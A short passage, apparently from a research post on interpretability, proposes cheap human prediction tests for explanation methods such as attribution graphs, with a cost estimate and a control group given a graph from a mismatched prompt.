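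Prediction tests can be cheap. Colin and colleagues put the cost at about $50 for each method and task, with 30 online participants. Testing attribution graphs would cost more, because few people can read them. Participants should predict the effects of interventions as well as the model's ordinary answers. A fair test would also give one group a graph from a different prompt, to show whether the graph's content helped or whether having any graph would have helped as much.
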